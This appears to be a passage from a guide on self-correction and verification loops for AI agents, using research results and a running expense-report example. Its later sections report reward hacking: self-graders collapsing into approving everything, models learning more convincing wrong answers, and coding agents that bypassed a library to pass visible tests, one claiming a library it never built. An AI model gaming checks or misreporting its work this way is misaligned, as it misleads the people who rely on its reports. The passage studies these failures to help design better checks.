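Most real feedback is less reliable than a word count. Tests that a model writes can be wrong, and a loop may then change correct code to pass them. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by first checking the programs that could supply the tests' expected answers. A model writes ten simple, slow programs for the same problem, and the software runs them on about 300 inputs and estimates each one's reliability from how their outputs agree. The most reliable program then supplies the expected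 answers. If none is reliable enough, the loop uses only the tests that came with the problem. With GPT-5.2 on 182 programming problems, the average number of misleading reports about correct code fell from 113 with an earlier correction method to 14. *ExeCRE* solved 72.8% of the problems, compared with 69.9% for the best of the other methods tested. The equivalent for an expense agent is to switch off a doubtful check instead of making revisions based on it.

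### Stopping rules and caps

No single stopping rule is enough, because each can end the loop too early or too late.

| Rule | When it applies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All checks pass | No finding remains | The output has an error that the checks miss |
| No improvement | The findings are as serious as in the last round | A slow repair stops halfway |
| Repetition or oscillation | A draft or answer matches an earlier one | The agent rewords the same error, so the software sees a new draft |
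| Return to an earlier version | The new version has more serious findings | The findings are wrong, and the new version was better |
| Iteration cap | The loop has used all its revisions | A useful repair needed one more round |

CyberCorrect uses most of these rules. It gives each answer an error score from 0 to 1, based on the agreement among five fresh solutions, the model's stated confidence and a check that each step follows from the last. The loop ends when the score changes by less than 0.05. If the answer reverts to the one from two rounds earlier, CyberCorrect picks the saved version with the lowest score. If the score rises by more than 0.1, CyberCorrect returns to the previous version.

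A stable score doesn't mean that the answer is right. CyberCorrect treats a score above 0.3 as a sign of error, but it would stop if the score went from 0.64 to 0.62. A builder's own version should label such an answer "not passed". After returning to an earlier version of the answer, it should also change the instruction or end the loop, or the agent may make the same bad revision again.

The rules seem to help. When CyberCorrect could not return to earlier versions, its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.1%, a difference of about 12 answers out of 440. Liu and Meng also tested a rule that stops the loop based on the model's confidence. It prevented harmful revisions, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

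The caps in use vary widely:

- CyberCorrect allows 3 revisions, to balance quality against cost. Its accuracy was 73.4% with a cap of one, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four.
- Rezaeian and colleagues tested a budget of 5 candidate plans on customer-service tasks. Compared with an unchecked plan, it raised the share of fully executable runs by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task.
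- Jiang and colleagues chose 8 revisions to allow repeated correction while limiting cost and the length of the conversation.
- Samanta and colleagues allowed 10 rounds for each of the three methods they compared.
- Dong and colleagues ran the multi-round methods in their comparison for 20.

None of these numbers is a sensible default for every agent. When the check is exact, the loop stops at the first correct output, so the only drawback of a higher cap is the expense of extra rounds. A cap of 3 would have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the word-count tasks by about 15 points. When the model judges its own work, extra rounds can also lower accuracy, so the cap should be lower, often just one revision. A builder can set the cap by running the loop for several rounds on a sample of real tasks, scoring every version and finding the last round in which corrections clearly outnumber corruptions.

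### When the cap is reached without a pass

The published algorithms for CyberCorrect and for the loop by Samanta and colleagues return the latest version when they reach the cap. This is risky because the user can't tell that version from an output that passed, and an earlier version may have been better.

If no version passes, the loop should return the one with the least serious findings, mark it as not passed, and list those findings. If two versions are equally good, the earlier one is safer because each revision may break something that no check covers. For an expense report, the software could submit the lines that passed and hold back the disputed one, if the company allows partial claims. If an error would have serious consequences, a person should decide what to do.

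A report may also reach the cap because the check is wrong. For example, the duplicate check may flag a correctly split hotel bill in every round, and the agent can then satisfy the check only by introducing an error. The agent should therefore be able to dispute a finding by citing the receipt and leaving the line unchanged. The dispute should go to a person instead of back into the loop. If many reports reach the cap on the same check, the builder should examine that check before raising the cap.

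### Revising or starting again

The agent could instead use the same calls to make fresh attempts without the failed draft. Tao and colleagues compared one revision with one fresh answer for five models on three tasks, repeating each test ten times. Revision was significantly worse in six of the 15 comparisons, including all five on film ratings, and eight showed no clear difference. Revision was significantly better in the remaining one, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% on questions about the order of events when it revised and 53.0% when it started again. They report no significant gain from revision in the paper's text, but this one appears in their detailed results.

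The models in those tests had no external feedback, and exact feedback can reverse the result. On the word-count tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol got 5.2% of its first drafts right. Nine independent drafts would include a correct one in at most 38% of cases, while one draft followed by eight revisions succeeded in 99.6%. For Qwen3 14B, which barely used the feedback, nine drafts would include a correct one in at most 19% of cases, while revision succeeded in 15.6%.

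To choose between revising and starting over, a builder can try both on a sample of failed outputs and count how often each produces a correct one. The agent's overall accuracy overestimates how often fresh attempts will succeed, because the tasks it has failed are harder than average. Correcting one line of an expense report uses far fewer tokens than rereading 30 receipts, so the test should give both methods the same number of tokens rather than the same number of attempts.

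A middle course is to keep the sound part and redo the rest. When Samanta and colleagues told models that an answer was wrong, restarting before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to produce a correct answer as restarting after it. The expense agent, for example, could keep the receipts it has read correctly and redo only the currency conversions.

Fresh attempts help only if the software can choose among them. For short answers, it can take the most common one. In the CyberCorrect study, a majority vote over five answers was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for Self-Refine and 79.8% for CyberCorrect. But CyberCorrect generates five solutions every time it checks an answer, so it used far more computation than the vote. The comparison therefore does not show that revision would beat voting with the same number of calls.

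Another method generates new drafts until enough checkers approve one. This works very well if the checkers make independent errors. Suppose 60% of drafts are right, and each checker approves 90% of right drafts and 25% of wrong ones. With one checker, 84.4% of the accepted drafts are right. If three checkers must all approve, 98.6% are right, and the agent needs an average of 2.3 drafts.

Now suppose a fifth of the wrong drafts contain an error that none of the three checkers can detect, such as the misread currency rule. Each checker still approves 25% of wrong drafts overall, because it approves all of these and about 6% of the rest. But now only 84.5% of the drafts that all three approve are right, almost the same as with one checker. The two extra checkers catch nearly all the other errors but never the misread rule, and they also reject more of the correct drafts.

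*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point mathematically for a model that repeatedly approves its own work. A builder who wants to require several approvals should first use the agent's real errors to measure how often all the checkers accept the same wrong draft. If this happens often, a check against a source document is likely to help more than another approval.

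## Training a model on its own checks

A developer can also use a check's verdicts to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs for a task, and each output gets a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

If the reward comes from a self-check, the model can score higher by doing better work or by judging more leniently. The share of outputs that the check accepts is:

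share accepted = a × c + (1 − a) × m

As before, a is the share of outputs that are right, and c and m are the shares of right and wrong outputs that pass. The check therefore accepts 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 77%, of the expense reports. If training made every report correct without changing the check, the check would accept 90%, because it would still reject 10% of correct reports. If training made the check approve everything without improving any reports, it would accept 100%, and the reward would be higher than if every report were correct.

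### When the same weights write and grade

*Soft-SVeRL* tested this directly. In its self-verified version, one 7-billion-parameter model both writes and grades:

1. The model receives a prompt and writes several answers.
2. In separate calls, the same model judges each answer against each item on a prepared checklist.
3. The reward depends on the share of items that the answer passes.
4. The training software updates the weights, which changes both the writer and the grader.

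Without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. The paper calls this "always-yes collapse" because the grader ends up approving nearly every item. Once good and bad answers get the same score, the reward can't train the model to produce good answers over bad ones.

When the grader was a fixed copy of the starting model, the trained model scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly its starting score. So the original grader was too weak to improve the model much, but it did no visible harm. The harm in the other run probably came from letting the grader change, although the two runs differed in length.

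The researchers added four safeguards:

- **Labelled examples.** The model also practises judging answers whose correct verdicts are known, and it loses reward for approving a failed requirement.
- **Replay.** Some of the model's recent answers become further judging exercises. The software labels an item as met if at least 75% of the model's own votes are yes, labels it as failed if at most 37.5% are, and leaves out the rest.
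- **A penalty on approval.** If an answer fails any item, training pushes down the grader's yes votes on that answer.
- **Repeated votes.** The model judges each item three or eight times instead of once.

| Version | IFEval accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, weaker penalty | 75.56% |
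| Labelled examples and replay, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Labelled examples and replay, 8 votes | 77.02% |

The penalty can also make deserved approvals less likely, since an answer that fails one item may meet the other four. That may be why the weaker penalty worked better.

The best version gained 3.1 points, or about 17 of the 541 test prompts, while separate, stronger graders had raised accuracy to 84–85% in longer runs. The safeguarded runs stopped at 100 steps, so they don't show that the safeguards would have prevented a collapse by step 400. The safeguards also need labelled examples, which a developer might have hoped to avoid by using a self-check.

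### A fixed grader can still be fooled

Freezing the grader stops it from becoming more lenient, but the model can still learn to produce errors that the grader misses. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separated the two effects in a model that draws images and scores how well they match the prompt, using either a frozen grader or one that shared the model's weights. In both cases, the model's own scores rose while the images got worse. On GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, the model lost 7.6 points with the frozen grader and 9.4 with the shared one, so most of the loss didn't require the grader to change.

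The frozen grader's correlation with a panel of outside scorers also fell, from 0.76 to 0.18, as the images became less like those it had started with. Retraining the grader on its own labels helped less each time. The successful remedy was to lock the grader after a short warm-up and get outside scores for a few of the images. A model trained with outside scores for only one image in 16 did better than one trained on outside scores for every image.

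The same thing can happen with a text model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, where the reward was the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as in training with the real answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

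Averaging the model's verdict with those of three other models didn't prevent the collapse. But when the grader had the correct answer in 1% of cases, accuracy slipped only slightly, and at 10% it stayed stable. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the collapse, so developers need to measure accuracy on a labelled sample during training.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on pairs of its own answers to grade-school mathematics questions, teaching it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. After training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. An untrained copy of the judge accepted 89% of the new wrong answers, compared with 65% of the old ones, so the errors themselves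 had become more convincing.

The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct can't be larger than the share that are wrong, so an accurate model has less room for this kind of inflation. When Zhou let the model reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap was 9 points instead of 74.

The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In a related version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and Zhou used the result as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better reward prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed flat. The method also needs a judge that can solve the task and a final answer to compare. Reading the currency on a receipt before looking at the expense line meets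 both conditions, but judging whether a trip was necessary does not.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

A safer method rewards the model for judging its work accurately and uses an outside source to check those judgments. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained a model only to judge its own answers, using labels from a program that had the correct answers. The model also became better at producing answers.

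The strongest competition results come from mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had the model write a proof followed by an assessment of it. A separately trained verifier scored the proof as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the training software combined two scores:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is the product of two numbers: 1 minus the difference between the model's score and the verifier's, and a rating of whether the faults the model names are real. If that rating is perfect, the rewards are as follows.

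| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model always earns more reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, but it earns even more for a correct proof. Without that higher reward for correct proofs, it might produce bad work that is easy to judge. *V₁* (2026), which trains a model to write and compare programs, warns of this risk. If the checker can earn reward on pairs of wrong programs, the generator may increasingly write empty ones. The checker may also give every program a safe middle score, so *V₁* rewards only confident scores that match the test results.

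The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored. At first it could get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the cited faults were real, which raised the average quality of the first verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96.

Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Afterwards, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. It did this in a large search with 64 checks per proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Human experts graded the proofs.

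However, strong results don't require the self-assessment part of the reward. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) largely followed the same reward design but gave self-assessment zero weight. Its system used several versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model to write, check and revise proofs. Official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal line.

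They also compared the versions as checkers on 300 mostly difficult proofs, accepting a proof only if every judgment gave it full marks. Three outside models supplied the correct labels.

| Checker | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| After reinforcement learning on proofs | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| After imitating examples of proofs and checks | 4.5% | 69.1% |
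| The two trained versions together | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The trained versions were much stricter, but they also rejected far more correct proofs. That suits a search that can keep revising a rejected proof, but an expense agent that blocked 81% of correct reports would be useless. Strictness also didn't remove shared errors. At the IMO, the checkers and the outside models both gave substantial credit to solutions to Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave those solutions one point each.

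Training can also improve repair. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) first trained a 30-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's examples of solving, checking and repairing. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeekMath-V2 graded the proofs. If fewer than half of the attempts at a problem passed, the failed ones became repair exercises, which made up about a fifth of later training. On a benchmark of olympiad proofs, the trained model scored 57.6% with one attempt and 70.2% when it could check and revise, so it still benefited from an explicit loop after training.

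### Learning to check from a stronger model

A model can also learn checking and repair by imitation, without any reward. Luo and colleagues propose a method for this after finding that terminal agents miss many of their errors and repair only about half of those they detect. A smaller model, the student, works on a task until it has a first complete solution. A stronger model, the teacher, then takes over with the same conversation history and files. Its instructions are to test the solution, repair any fault and test again.

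The researchers kept only runs whose final result passed the task's official tests. They then deleted the special instructions and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's part of each run. They kept the student's own part as context but didn't train the student to reproduce it.

In the comparison method, the teacher did each task from start to finish and the student trained on the whole record. Both methods used the same tasks, about 7,500 for each student, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher. The table shows the share of tasks solved on TerminalBench 2.1 and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that the training didn't cover.

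| Student | Test | Before training | Whole runs copied | Checking and repair copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

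On TerminalBench, students trained with the method scored 9.74 to 16.85 points higher than untrained students and 4.49 to 8.61 points higher than students trained to copy whole runs. Copying whole runs also badly damaged performance on SWE-bench, a loss the method mostly avoided.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that a student that copies whole runs learns only from checks of the teacher's solutions, but later has to check its own, which contain different mistakes. This is supported by a further test in which the teacher did all the checking. The 9B student solved 33.3% of tasks after training on its own first solutions and 29.2% after training on the teacher's. First solutions from two other Qwen models gave results in between, but those varied too much from run to run to rank.

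Accuracy rose by 12.7 points on average. Checking and repair after the first solution accounted for 7.2 of those points, and better first solutions for the other 5.5, even though the student was never trained to imitate a first solution. The method needs a stronger model and a reliable test of the final result. To train an expense agent this way, a company could have a stronger model continue from the agent's draft reports and keep only the runs that end in a report an accountant has approved.

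### Agents that build to the visible tests

An agent can work toward passing a check it was never trained on, because it can run the check while it works. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave coding agents a working data table written in React, a framework for web interfaces. The agents had to rebuild it in another framework, Angular, as a library of parts that other programs could reuse.

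The researchers used 222 tests to check the table's behaviour. A library has no visible output of its own, so the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both running in GitHub Copilot, each attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. The researchers also checked whether four functions (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) really worked through the library.

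| Access to the tests | Claude's scores | GPT's scores | Runs where the page bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Could run them, with a warning that they were not the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Could run them, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. Scores were nearly perfect when the agents had the tests, but in seven runs the agent wrote at least one function directly into the demonstration page, leaving the library's version missing or unused. The researchers confirmed this by disabling the unused library code and finding that the tests still passed. In one GPT run, the agent built no library but described one in its closing message.

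The one low score among the runs with access also fits the pattern, because in that run GPT never ran the tests and built a real library, which passed 161 of them. Claude bypassed its library in only two of six runs, both without the warning, while GPT did so in every run where it used the tests. With three runs per cell and one task, these differences only roughly show how common the problem is.

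A fixed list of validation functions carries the same risk if the agent can run it. Suppose the functions read a preview of the expense report, but the company pays from separate entries in its accounting system. The agent could correct the preview until every check passes and leave the wrong amounts in the accounting system. The checks should therefore read the accounting entries.

### Hidden and varied checks

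The usual response is to hide or vary the checks. Hiding only their code is not enough, because the problem arose even though Ma and colleagues' agents saw only the names of the tests and whether each had passed. Withholding the tests entirely prevented the problem, but the agents also lost feedback that would have helped them finish the library. Ma and colleagues suggest intermediate options, such as showing only the number of failures or running the tests once at the end, but have not tested them.

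A hidden check also has to test what it is meant to measure. Any demonstration page that behaved correctly would pass the 222 tests, whether or not it used the library. In the runs without test access, the agents had built no page, and the researchers connected each library to a page of their own. Doing the same in every run would have exposed the missing functions.

Using different checkers helps little if they share the same weaknesses. When Zhou trained a model against three judges that all had to accept an answer, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, not used in training, also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, showing the grader a few correct answers worked better than adding graders.

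The company could let the expense agent use the six known checks to repair its reports and have an accountant compare a random sample of the finished reports with the receipts. If more of the reports pass the six checks but the accountant finds as many errors as before, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the checks. The accountant should draw a new sample each time, because a sample is no longer an independent test once the agent has used the findings from it to correct its work.
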